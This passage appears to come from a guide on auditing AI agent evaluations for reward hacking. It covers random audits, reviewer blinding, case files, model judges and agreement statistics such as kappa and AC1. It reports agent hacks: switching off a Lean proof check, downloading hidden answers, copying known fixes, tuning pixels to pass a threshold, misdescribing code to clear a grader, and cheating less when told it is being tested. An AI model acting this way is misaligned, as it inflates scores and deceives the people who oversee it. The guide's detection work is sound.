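This is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when a random sample of *n* contains no cases. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Five per cent of 340 is 17, so up to about 17 hacks may remain among the unflagged passes.

The rule is an approximation. An exact calculation that accounts for drawing 60 runs from only 340 gives an upper limit of 15 runs. The Wilson interval, which Luo and colleagues use for their rates, gives 6%, or about 20 runs, because it is two-sided and slightly more cautious when the sample contains no cases. All three figures are upper limits rather than best guesses, and the true number may well be zero.

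Now suppose reviewers confirm 45 hacks among the 60 flagged passes. The evaluator can report 355 successes, but the audit is also consistent with about 338. That gap would make little difference to a claim that a model leads its rival by 100 tasks, but it could reverse a lead of ten.

| Result of the random audit | Upper limit | Hacks that may remain among the 340 |
|---|---|---|
| No hacks in 30 | 10% | 34 |
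| No hacks in 60 | 5% | 17 |
| One hack in 60 | about 8% | 26 |
| No hacks in 150 | 2% | 7 |

The limit holds only if the reviewers recognise every hack they see. If they miss one in five, the limit for a clean sample of 60 rises from 5% to just over 6%, or about 21 runs. The reviewers should therefore read the whole log with the intended solution at hand. Running the same model judge again would tend to repeat its mistakes.

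A pooled sample can also hide a difference between models. If the 340 passes came equally from two models and the auditors read 30 from each, the limit for each model is 10%, or 17 of its 170 passes. An evaluator who wants to compare the models needs a large enough sample from each. If the auditors do find a hack, the evaluator should search every run for the same method, because one unfamiliar exploit often means the screens have missed others like it.

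A few very long tasks can determine an agent's time horizon, so reviewers should read every passing run on those tasks and randomly sample passing runs on the rest.

### Why failed runs need a sample too

A verifier can also reject good work. In nine of *EvilGenie*'s 154 problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid answers. For some of these, an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding answers or changing the tests, so the verifier would fail a correct program and pass a hack.

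An evaluator who reviews only passes can lower a model's score but never raise it. Suppose 200 runs failed, and reviewers read a random 40 and find that the verifier wrongly rejected two. The best estimate is that it wrongly rejected ten of the 200. With a sample this small, the true number could easily be several times higher or lower, but even ten would offset a good part of the hacks the evaluator removed.

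Failures may also have nothing to do with ability. Of the 23 Grok 4.20 runs that Kouremetis and colleagues excluded, 18 ended within six messages, and in 13 the agent used no tools. Counting those as failed attempts would have scored the model on work it never started. AISI once made a hacking task impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly. In trying to get around the problem, the model ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems and set off a security alert.

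Failed runs are essential to a study of behaviour. In Kouremetis and colleagues' baseline, agents attempted to cheat in 167 runs and passed in 78 of them, so an audit of passes alone would have missed 89 attempts, more than half. *EvilGenie* also includes agents that hardcoded a few test answers and still failed the visible tests. These runs don't inflate a capability score, but leaving them out would make the agents look more honest than they were.

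## Blinding the reviewers and reaching a verdict

The screens and random samples produce a queue of runs for reviewers to judge. Reviewers' hopes or suspicions about a model can sway their judgments, much as knowing which treatment a patient received sways assessors in medical trials.

### What to hide, and until when

| Information | What hiding it prevents | When reviewers can see it |
|---|---|---|
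| Model and developer | Trusting or distrusting a run because of the model's reputation | After all verdicts are final |
| Effect on the headline score | Bending a verdict because one run would change the result | After all verdicts are final |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Going along with a colleague | After casting their own vote |
| Automatic flags | Treating a flag as proof, or its absence as clearance | After a first verdict |
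| Verifier's result | Excusing a shortcut because the work passed | After writing down what the agent did |

Knowing which model ran a command can help a reviewer judge it. Luo and colleagues found hacks in most of Claude Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro passes and in none of GPT-6 Astra's, so a doubtful command is more likely to be part of a hack if Fable 5 ran it. Reviewers who used that fact might get more verdicts right, but the new score would then partly reflect the earlier findings, and reviewers would keep ruling against a model in doubtful cases after it had stopped cheating.

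Reviewers who receive only flagged runs know that each one was flagged. To hide the flags, the evaluator can shuffle the flagged passes together with the random sample of unflagged ones, which someone has to read anyway. Flags help reviewers find the relevant step in a long log, so it makes sense to reveal them after a first verdict, let the reviewer revise it, and keep both versions.

The verifier's result is harder to withhold. If the queue contains only passes, reviewers know the result of every run, so the evaluator has to mix in some failed runs. Reviewers also need the verifier's output to decide whether a shortcut caused the pass, but they can write down what the agent did before they open it.

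Some clues to the model's identity will remain after blinding. In Luo and colleagues' audit, most of the Anthropic models ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models in SWE-agent or Codex. These programs, called harnesses, connect a model to its tools, and each has its own tool names and log format. Even if a coordinator deletes the word "Claude" from a Claude Code log, a reviewer could still recognize the harness and guess that the model is Anthropic's.

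Running every model in the same harness would remove this clue, but it might change how the models behave. In *BAITBENCH*, a test of whether agents exploit flaws in machine learning data, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) moved two models from their usual harnesses to a shared one. The hacking rate rose by 4.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but the interval for GPT-5.4 reached 13 points. Converting the logs to a common format after the runs is safer because it cannot affect them.

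A reviewer who has read hundreds of runs may recognise a model from its code comments or phrasing. Rewriting those would tamper with the evidence, so the evaluator can instead ask reviewers to guess the model after each verdict. With four equally common models, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, the blinding has largely failed, and the evaluator should check whether they were harsher on the models they recognised.

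### An audit that hid the result

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are based on bugs that programmers have already fixed. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full log, but not whether the verifier had passed the run, and had to decide whether Claude had retrieved the known fix.

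In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of runs, it extracted the fix from the project's version history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer.

Hiding the result worked here because the auditor only had to decide whether the agent had downloaded a fix, which doesn't depend on whether the tests later passed. Jain did not compare this auditor with one that knew the results, so we can't tell from this audit how much the blinding mattered. Jain also reports no human check of the verdicts.

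Cursor also reran the tasks after removing the version history and blocking most internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had needed the answer every time it retrieved one, only the other 37% of passes would have remained, and the score would have been about 32%. The model could evidently fix most of these bugs without looking up the answer.

### What goes into the case file

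*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two hacks that show why reviewers need more than the final submission. In the first, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose central checker, the kernel, verifies each proof. The agent added a setting to its source code that switched off the kernel check, then submitted an invalid proof. The verifier rebuilt everything from scratch in a separate environment, but the setting was part of the submission, so the rebuild made no difference. A reviewer has to see both the submitted code and how the verifier used it.

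The second task was to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. The agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another agent solved the same task honestly from the supplied data, and both runs received full marks. Reviewers can tell which method an agent used from its commands and the network record, but not from a correct final file.

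Sometimes a verdict depends on several pieces of evidence together. In a run that Luo and colleagues audited, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduced a picture with a similarity above 0.99 to pass the verifier. The submitted code had an odd rule that changed the brightness of certain pixels in row 900. The log showed that the agent had found those pixels by comparing its output with the target picture, and that the rule raised the similarity from 0.988 to 0.994. The code alone would look strange but harmless. Even with all the evidence, Luo and colleagues had only low confidence in their verdict that the pass was unearned.

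| Item in the case file | What it helps a reviewer decide |
|---|---|
| Task text and rules, exactly as the agent received them | Which methods the agent could know were forbidden |
| Intended ability and a reference solution | Whether the submission does the tested work |
| Every command and its output, in order | What the agent saw, and whether it had a working solution first |
| File changes, including ones it later reversed | Whether it altered tests or grading code |
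| Network record | Whether it downloaded an answer |
| Final submission | What the verifier actually graded |
| Verifier's code, inputs and output | Whether a shortcut affected the result |

Reviewers need the complete log. In 314 hacked runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. A reviewer who reads only the opening plan and the final answer will miss many of these attempts. Other attempts relied on a weakness that the verifier did not have, and annotators could recognise these only because the verifier's records were still available.

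Zheng and colleagues also tested how much it helps to have evidence from outside the agent's log. Their system records events such as which files the verifier received, and it was right in 121 of the 126 cases it decided (96%). A model that saw only the log and the result was right in 36% of its cases. The gap looks larger than it is, because the figures come from different samples and the first leaves out 18 cases where the system reached no verdict. Counting those 18 as mistakes would lower its accuracy to 84%, still far better than 36%.

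A smaller case file can be enough for a narrower question. Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector for GSO, a set of tasks on making software faster. The detector's case file includes the relevant tests, an expert's solution, the agent's solution and a short set of criteria. This works well for catching an agent that gained speed by removing a feature, but comparing the two solutions won't reveal where the agent got its code.

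### The agent's own account

The agent's written reasoning can explain an ambiguous action. In one run that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. The installed copy of jq already contained the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A reviewer who saw only the commands might mistake its search for ordinary research.

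An agent's account can also make a hack look legitimate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports on tests of Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that contain a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. Looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its solutions. The numbers in the code were slightly different from the ones the model said it had used, and the difference changed what the solution did.

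peralice calls these findings very tentative, after only a couple of days' work. But the episode shows how easily a reviewer could clear a hack by trusting the agent's explanation over its code. The remedy in that case was to compare each stated number with the one in the program.

Model judges have the same weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting agents' reasoning while leaving their actions unchanged raised the rate at which judges wrongly accepted failed work by up to 90%. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), some judges missed hacks because they relied too much on the agent's view of its work. They did better when they compared the agent's actions with what a legitimate solution would look like.

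Models also differ in how much they disclose. Among runs that both judges in Prasad and colleagues' study called hacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned the validity of its method in 34.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1%. Disclosure also depends on the prompt. In 238 pairs of runs, an agent used a shortcut both with and without a rule against it. The agent called the method invalid or questionable in 9.7% of the runs without the rule and 26.5% of those with it. A reviewer who relied on such admissions would find nearly three times as many knowing hacks with the rule as without it, even though the agents hacked in every run.

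A good compromise is to withhold the agent's reasoning and final summary from the reviewer at first. The reviewer decides from the actions and files whether the pass is legitimate, then reads the agent's account to judge whether any hack was deliberate. If that account mentions something the reviewer missed, such as a file the agent had read, the reviewer can check the log and change the verdict, but an unsupported explanation should not be enough to change it.

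This order doesn't work for a puzzle that an agent solves entirely in its reasoning, because there may be no commands to examine. The reasoning can also look innocent. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives an example in which the problem's ID number reveals the answer and the model uses it without saying so. The paper proposes a test that cuts the reasoning off at different points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model scores well after a small fraction of its reasoning, it probably took a shortcut. A very easy problem could give the same result, so a suspicious score still needs a closer look.

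### When reviewers disagree

METR leaves the final decision on flagged runs to several human reviewers, but its published description includes no rule for resolving their disagreements. Zheng and colleagues had three people independently review each of 456 runs and then settled the differences.

Having a third person read every run may be unnecessary. Suppose that reviewers choose only between legitimate and unearned, that each is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two reviewers will then agree on the right verdict in 81% of runs, agree on the wrong one in 1%, and disagree in 18%. If a third reviewer decides the disagreements and is right in 90% of them, the panel's overall accuracy is

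81% + (0.9 × 18%) = 97.2%.

Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree has the same accuracy as a majority vote of three on every run, because a third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. It takes an average of 2.18 readings per run instead of three.

Reviewers' mistakes are usually correlated. If the same misleading summary fools all three reviewers on a panel, the extra votes add nothing, and in the worst case the panel is no more accurate than one reviewer. Choosing reviewers with different expertise and withholding the agent's account until after the first reading should help more than adding reviewers.

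Discussion works best when reviewers disagree about a fact. For example, one reviewer may have noticed that the agent opened the official fix before it had a working solution, and the other can confirm this in a minute. But as on medical committees, a confident reviewer can persuade others without new evidence. The two reviewers can limit this risk by exchanging only the log entries they relied on and voting again before anyone calls in a third.

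If the reviewers agree about the facts but read the rules differently, a majority vote will produce a verdict without resolving the ambiguity, so another panel might decide a similar run the other way. The reviewers should instead send the question through the charter's amendment procedure.

Requiring a unanimous vote to reject a pass protects honest runs but misses more hacks, because a hack stands as a success if even one reviewer misses it. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection*, the three best model judges unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the harmless runs.

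### Using models as judges

Evaluators with thousands of runs usually need models to do most of the judging. Luo and colleagues used this sequence in their audit:

1. A primary judge reads the log, the automatic flags, the verifier's output and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation.
2. If the label is legitimate, a second judge looks for evidence of a violation. If the label is unearned or a violation, a different second judge tests whether the cited evidence holds up.
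3. If the first two judges disagree, the case goes to another model for a final decision.

Disagreements between judges changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases, and a single judge would have left those verdicts in place. If that rate applies to the whole audit, it amounts to about 300 passes, enough to affect a close comparison between models.

The second judge that challenges passes ruled legitimate does not see the primary judge's verdict, so it has to build its own case from the log. The one that challenges passes ruled unearned sees the verdict and the reasons for it. It has to be told which evidence to check, but a persuasive argument could lead it to overlook an innocent explanation. An evaluator could give it the cited log entries and withhold the primary judge's argument.

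In one disputed run, the instructions asked for new behaviour in a subscription system, but an existing test required the old behaviour. The agent noticed the conflict, followed the instructions and disclosed that one test still failed. The primary judge called the pass unearned because the agent had not resolved the ambiguity. The second judge called it legitimate, but the final label stayed unearned. The second judge seems to have had the better case, since the agent did what the instructions asked and was open about the conflict.

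In BaitBench, two models judge every run. Each of its three tasks asks an agent to build a program that makes predictions from a table of data, and each contains a planted shortcut:

- In one, the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up their typical values.
- In another, the public test contains near-copies of training examples, so the agent can copy their answers.
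- In the last, the labels are random coin flips, so any real gain above 50% accuracy comes from fitting the particular test answers.

The shortcuts stop working on a hidden test with new data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each receive a file with the agent's reads and writes, its calls to the scoring program, its final code and summary, and its scores on both tests. They decide whether the run was a reward hack and, if so, classify the method. Their definition includes ordinary tuning that overfits the public test, so some of these "hacks" are better described as unearned passes.

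The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. The hidden score probably made many verdicts easy, because a solution that used a shortcut performed much worse on new data. On the coin-flip task, agreement fell to 86.4%, and GPT-5.4 found hacks in 21.0% of runs while Claude found them in 11.7%. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for random noise. For example, if a program gets 13 of 20 coin flips right, luck alone would do at least as well about 13% of the time. Unless the charter fixes a threshold, one judge may accept that result as chance while another calls it overfitting.

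The judges could agree and still be wrong. Prasad and colleagues had people label a small set of runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. In five of 23 runs where the judges agreed, the human label differed from theirs. The result is a poor guide to the overall error rate because the sample deliberately favoured hard cases, but it shows that two models can make the same mistake.

Both judges came from model families whose agents were also being evaluated. To check for favouritism, Prasad and colleagues used the other developers' agents as a baseline. The rates below, calculated from their counts, show how often each judge found a hack.

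| Agents | Claude judge | GPT judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek | 48.6% | 53.3% | 4.7 points |
| Claude | 70.0% | 75.6% | 5.6 points |
| GPT | 48.9% | 51.1% | 2.2 points |

The GPT judge was stricter overall, so its higher rate for Claude agents does not by itself show bias. Bias would appear as a change in the difference between the judges. Compared with the baseline, the Claude judge was about 0.8 points more lenient towards Claude agents, and the GPT judge was about 2.5 points more lenient towards GPT agents. Neither effect was statistically significant, although the interval for the GPT judge, from 0.1 points harsher to 4.9 points more lenient, barely included zero. A third judge from an unrelated family, GLM-5.2, found hacks in 59.5% of runs, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. Any favouritism was therefore small on these tasks, but an evaluator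 comparing two close rivals would still do well to use a judge from neither family.

### Testing judges on cases with known answers

An evaluator needs runs with known correct verdicts to measure how often a judge is wrong. One source is tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Luo and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, which alters programming tasks so that the instructions and the tests contradict each other. For example, the instructions might specify a list in ascending order while the test accepts only descending order. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so every pass exploits the evaluation, and a judge that calls one legitimate is wrong. These passes are less useful for testing judgments about intent, because an agent may believe that the test is right and the instructions contain a typo.

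Another source is planted shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with shortcuts such as a hidden solution file or an exploitable bug in the game code. Software checks every action against fixed rules and records a hack when, for instance, the agent opens the solution file. The average hack rate across twelve models was 17.2%, so these games supply both hacked and clean runs.

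Roth and colleagues used the games to compare agents, but an evaluator can also use the game logs to test judges. The evaluator removes the software's labels, gives the logs to the judge, and counts the hacks the judge misses and the clean runs it wrongly flags. The software labels a run as a hack if the agent opened the solution file, even if the agent had already solved the puzzle, so a judge that considers whether the shortcut affected the result may disagree for a good reason. The software also misses exploits that nobody planted.

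Known cases also help to set a judge's threshold. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), judges rated suspicion from 0 to 10, but different judges used different parts of the scale, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each judge in each environment. An evaluator who replaces the judge model or moves it to a new set of tasks should set a new threshold.

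Planted hacks may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and newer models may avoid them. In one of peralice's environments, a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A test set for judges should therefore include natural hacks that people have confirmed, along with honest runs that look suspicious.

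The evaluator can add some of these cases, unmarked, to the human reviewers' queue as well. If reviewers miss a known hack, the evaluator can find out whether the case file lacked the evidence or the reviewers overlooked it, and fix the problem before the verdicts are final.

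## Measuring agreement between reviewers

The evaluator can use runs whose correct verdict is known to measure how often reviewers are wrong, but these runs are only a small part of the queue. For the other runs, the evaluator can at least check whether two reviewers who apply the same criteria to the same log reach the same verdict. If they often disagree, the score depends partly on who reviewed which run.

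### From a table of verdicts to kappa

In a hypothetical evaluation of 200 runs, 120 are surface passes. Reviewers A and B separately read all 120 and accept each as legitimate or reject it as unearned.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| A rejects | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 96 | 24 | 120 |

The reviewers agree on 104 of the 120 passes, or 86.7%. But they would agree on many passes even if their verdicts were unrelated. Reviewer A accepts 73.3% of the passes and Reviewer B accepts 80%, so by chance both would accept 73.3% × 80% = 58.7% of them. Both would reject another 26.7% × 20% = 5.3%, which brings chance agreement to 64%.

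Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.867 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.63

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. An example in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* shows why correcting for chance agreement is useful. Two observers agree on 80 of 100 cases, but their kappa is 0 because one of them answered "no" every time.

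Agreement and kappa also depend on which runs are included. If the evaluator added the 80 failed runs to the table and counted each as rejected by both reviewers, agreement would rise to 92% and kappa to 0.84, even though A and B would still disagree about the same 16 passes. An evaluator who mixes failed runs into the queue to hide the verifier's result from the reviewers should therefore leave those runs out of this calculation.

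### High agreement with a low kappa

Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs to check the team's model judges. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 runs (87.2%). That rate is almost the same as in the invented evaluation, but their kappa was only 0.25.

Luo and colleagues did not publish the full table of verdicts, but the table below reconstructs it from their figures. The same annotator was harsher on all five split runs, so those runs belong in a single cell.

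| Reconstructed counts | Lenient annotator: unearned | Lenient annotator: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh annotator: unearned | 33 | 5 | 38 |
| Harsh annotator: legitimate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 6 | 39 |

With these counts, chance agreement is (38 × 33 + 1 × 6) / 39² = 82.84%, and

κ = (0.8718 − 0.8284) / (1 − 0.8284) = 0.25.

If the annotators had agreed on 32 unearned passes and two legitimate ones, kappa would have been 0.40. If they had agreed on 34 unearned passes and no legitimate ones, it would have been 0. The only other table that fits reverses the counts, with one pass that both annotators called unearned and 33 that both called legitimate.

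The annotators' three-way labels rule out the mirror image. When the annotators also separated reward hacks from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 runs, so disagreements rose from five to eight. The three extra disagreements must be about passes that both annotators called unearned, and the mirror image has only one such pass.

Kappa is low here because nearly every run got the same label. Chance alone would produce 83% agreement, so the annotators could exceed it by at most 17 percentage points, and their five disagreements removed most of that margin. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares how strongly it affects several measures of agreement.

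A simple model from the University of York page shows how the mix of runs affects kappa. The reviewers in the earlier example are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. If they are also equally accurate on both kinds of run, they agree on 82% of runs whatever the mix, but kappa falls sharply as unearned passes become rare.

| Share of passes that are unearned | Agreement | Kappa |
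|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 |

The same thing happens with model judges. In BaitBench, by Prasad and colleagues, two judges agreed on 96.6% of Kimi K2.5's runs and 95.0% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but kappa was 0.90 for both. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 67% for Kimi and 50% for DeepSeek.

A low kappa can still be a useful warning. In the reconstructed table, the lenient annotator found six legitimate passes, and the harsh one accepted only one of them. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy of reporting agreement on each verdict separately. The usual calculation doubles the number of runs on which both reviewers gave that verdict, then divides by the total number of times they gave it. The result is 66/71, or 93%, for "unearned" and 2/7, or 29%, for "legitimate", though the second figure comes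 from only six runs.

The reconstruction also affects how much weight to give Luo and colleagues' check of their judges. The model judges matched the human label in all 31 runs where the annotators had agreed on the three-way label, but the comparison left out the eight runs where the annotators disagreed, which were presumably among the hardest. Across all 39 runs, the judges could have matched either annotator anywhere from 79% to 100% of the time.

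According to the reconstruction, 30 of the 31 agreed runs were unearned passes and one was legitimate. Across the whole audit, about 9% of passes were unearned, so a random sample of 39 would have contained three or four. The sample must therefore have heavily favoured suspicious runs. The perfect match is reasonable evidence that the judges recognise unearned passes like those in the sample. It gives almost no information about how often they wrongly reject legitimate runs, or how many unearned passes remain among those they accepted.

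### Alternatives to kappa

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two verdicts. The formula is then 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.74 for Luo and colleagues' check. With three verdicts, chance agreement is one third, which gives the 0.69 they report for their three-way labels. PABAK contains no more information than raw agreement, but a large gap between PABAK and kappa shows that the verdicts are lopsided or that one reviewer is stricter.

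Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different correction called AC1. Gwet gives an example in which two raters both say "yes" in 118 of 125 cases and disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement in such cases. Raters guess only when they are unsure, and if they had guessed often, their verdicts would have been more evenly divided. AC1 therefore sets chance agreement at

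2*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the average share of cases to which the two raters give one of the verdicts. In Luo and colleagues' check, *p* is 91% for "unearned", so chance agreement is 16% and AC1 is 0.85.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a measure such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. Many agent evaluations would meet that condition, since reviewers usually accept most passes. But AC1 can make careless reviewing look good, as the next table shows. The table's last two rows use the University of York's artificial data, with "yes" read as a rejection.

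| Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evaluation | 86.7% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Luo and colleagues' check, reconstructed | 87.2% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| One reviewer rejects 20%, the other accepts everything | 80% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Both reject 20%, with no relation between their verdicts | 68% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

A reviewer who accepted every pass without opening a log would get an AC1 of 0.76. Such a high score is a serious drawback when the review is meant to find a small number of hacks. Kappa is the better default, as long as the evaluator also reports agreement on each verdict. When one verdict dominates, AC1 or PABAK is worth adding to show how much of a low kappa comes from the imbalance.

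Kappa in its basic form needs two reviewers who have both read every run. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing verdicts, so it suits an evaluation in which five people share the queue and a different pair reads each run. It compares the disagreement reviewers had with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all their verdicts together:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

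With two reviewers and complete data, alpha is usually close to kappa. Alpha is 0.63 for the invented evaluation and 0.23 for Luo and colleagues' check, so it doesn't remove the paradox.

Whichever measure evaluators choose, they should calculate it from the reviewers' first, separate votes. Votes cast after a discussion are not independent, and a third reviewer who reads only disputed runs sees an unrepresentative sample. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) provides a free package for the statistics program R that covers kappa, AC1 and alpha.

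### More than two verdicts

Reviewers may also choose "unclear", or separate hacks from other unearned passes. Merging such categories afterwards can lower kappa even when agreement rises. When Luo and colleagues merged their two kinds of unearned pass, agreement rose from 79.5% to 87.2%, but kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.25 because the agreement expected by chance rose even more, from about 55% to 83%.

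Because these verdicts are nested, a single agreement figure can also hide poor agreement on one category. Reviewers might agree well about which passes are unearned but poorly about which of those are hacks. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* proposes a version of kappa for hierarchical categories and advises checking kappa for each category as well as overall.

When the verdicts have a natural order, such as legitimate, unclear and unearned, weighted kappa can penalise a disagreement between neighbouring verdicts less than one between opposite ends. The result depends heavily on the weights. In another University of York example, a doctor and a health visitor rated the physical health of 366 patients on a four-step scale. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 when the penalty grew in proportion to the number of steps between the two ratings, and 0.35 when it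 grew with the square of that number. An evaluator who wants to use weights should put them in the charter.

### The trouble with fixed labels

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On that scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example.

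The invented evaluation's 0.63 would count as "substantial". But A and B disagree about 16 of the 200 runs, or 8%, which is enough to decide a close comparison between two models. The same agreement might be adequate if one model led by 60 runs. According to the University of York page, what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

The labels also don't account for the mix of runs. In the model with 90% accurate reviewers, agreement drops from "substantial" to "slight" when unearned passes fall from 50% to 2%, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. The labels don't carry over to other measures either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that Landis and Koch's scale is inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

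### When one reviewer is stricter

In the invented evaluation, A alone rejected 12 passes and B alone rejected 4. If they were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The split suggests that A is stricter, but it could still be chance. In Luo and colleagues' check, all eight three-way disagreements went the same way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

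Kappa is a poor way to detect one-sided disagreement because it rises slightly as the imbalance grows. The reviewers' overall rejection rates move apart, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. If A and B had each rejected eight passes alone, kappa would have been 0.627. With the actual split of 12 and 4 it is 0.630, and if A had made all 16 lone rejections it would have been 0.636. This is the second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described, and the effect can be larger. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases, and kappa is 0.17 when the 40 disagreements are evenly split but 0.24 when they split 35 to 5.

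Landis and Koch tested whether two doctors' overall rates of diagnosis differed, and separately measured how well the doctors agreed about individual patients. They used data from two neurologists who had each classified the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg into one of four categories. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 56% of the patients, while a colleague from New Orleans did so in 30%. The two neurologists chose the same category for only 43% of patients.

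For the agent runs, a rough way to separate random disagreement from a difference in strictness is to cancel the four passes that only B rejected against four of the twelve that only A rejected. The remaining eight are the net effect of A's greater strictness, and they are why A accepts 88 passes and B accepts 96. Random disagreement makes individual verdicts unreliable but tends to even out in the total, while greater strictness always lowers the total.

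A difference in strictness between reviewers is especially harmful when they read different models' runs. If reviewer A judged all of one model's passes and reviewer B judged all of another's, the second model would have about 7 percentage points more of its passes accepted, even if the models were equally good. The evaluator should spread each model's runs evenly among the reviewers, and make a separate agreement table for each model in case one reviewer is harsher on only some models.

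The reviewers' written reasons help determine how to reduce the disagreement. If most of the 12 cases that only A rejected involve public libraries, A and B probably read one rule differently, and the charter needs an amendment. If the reasons have nothing in common, A may require less evidence than B to reject a pass, and the reviewers need to discuss the standard of proof using practice cases. If each reviewer keeps missing log entries that the other found, improving the case file would help more.

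A model judge can also be stricter than people despite a good kappa. Hu and colleagues had a person label how openly models disclosed their hacks in the reasoning from 150 hacked runs. GPT-5.5 matched 87.3% of those labels, with a kappa of 0.70. But the person found deceptive reasoning in 24.0% of the sample, while GPT-5.5 found it in 35.4% of the 491 runs from which the sample came. If GPT-5.5's rate was similar in the sample, then in nearly all of the 19 disagreements GPT-5.5 labeled the reasoning deceptive and the person did not.

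### Small samples

The University of York page gives a formula for the standard error of kappa, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of runs to another:

SE(κ) = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *p*ₑ)²) ]

Here *p* is the observed agreement, *p*ₑ is the chance agreement and *n* is the number of runs. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. For the invented evaluation, the standard error is 0.086 and the interval is 0.46 to 0.80. The evaluator would need about four times as many double-read runs to halve the interval's width.

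For Luo and colleagues' 39 runs, the formula gives an interval from −0.36 to 0.86. This is only a rough guide because the formula requires more than about five disagreements, and the sample had five. One different verdict from the harsh annotator would have changed kappa a great deal. Accepting one more of the passes that the lenient annotator accepted would have raised it to 0.46, and rejecting the one pass they both accepted would have lowered it to 0.

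Raw agreement also needs a confidence interval. The Wilson method, which Luo and colleagues use for their hacking rates, gives an interval of 73% to 94% for the 87.2% agreement. For the 120 passes in the invented evaluation, the interval is 79% to 92%.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but agents often attempt the same task several times. If one ambiguous instruction makes the reviewers disagree about all six attempts at a task, the formulas treat one dispute as six independent ones, and the interval will be too narrow. The evaluator can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculating kappa each time.

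### Mistakes that reviewers share

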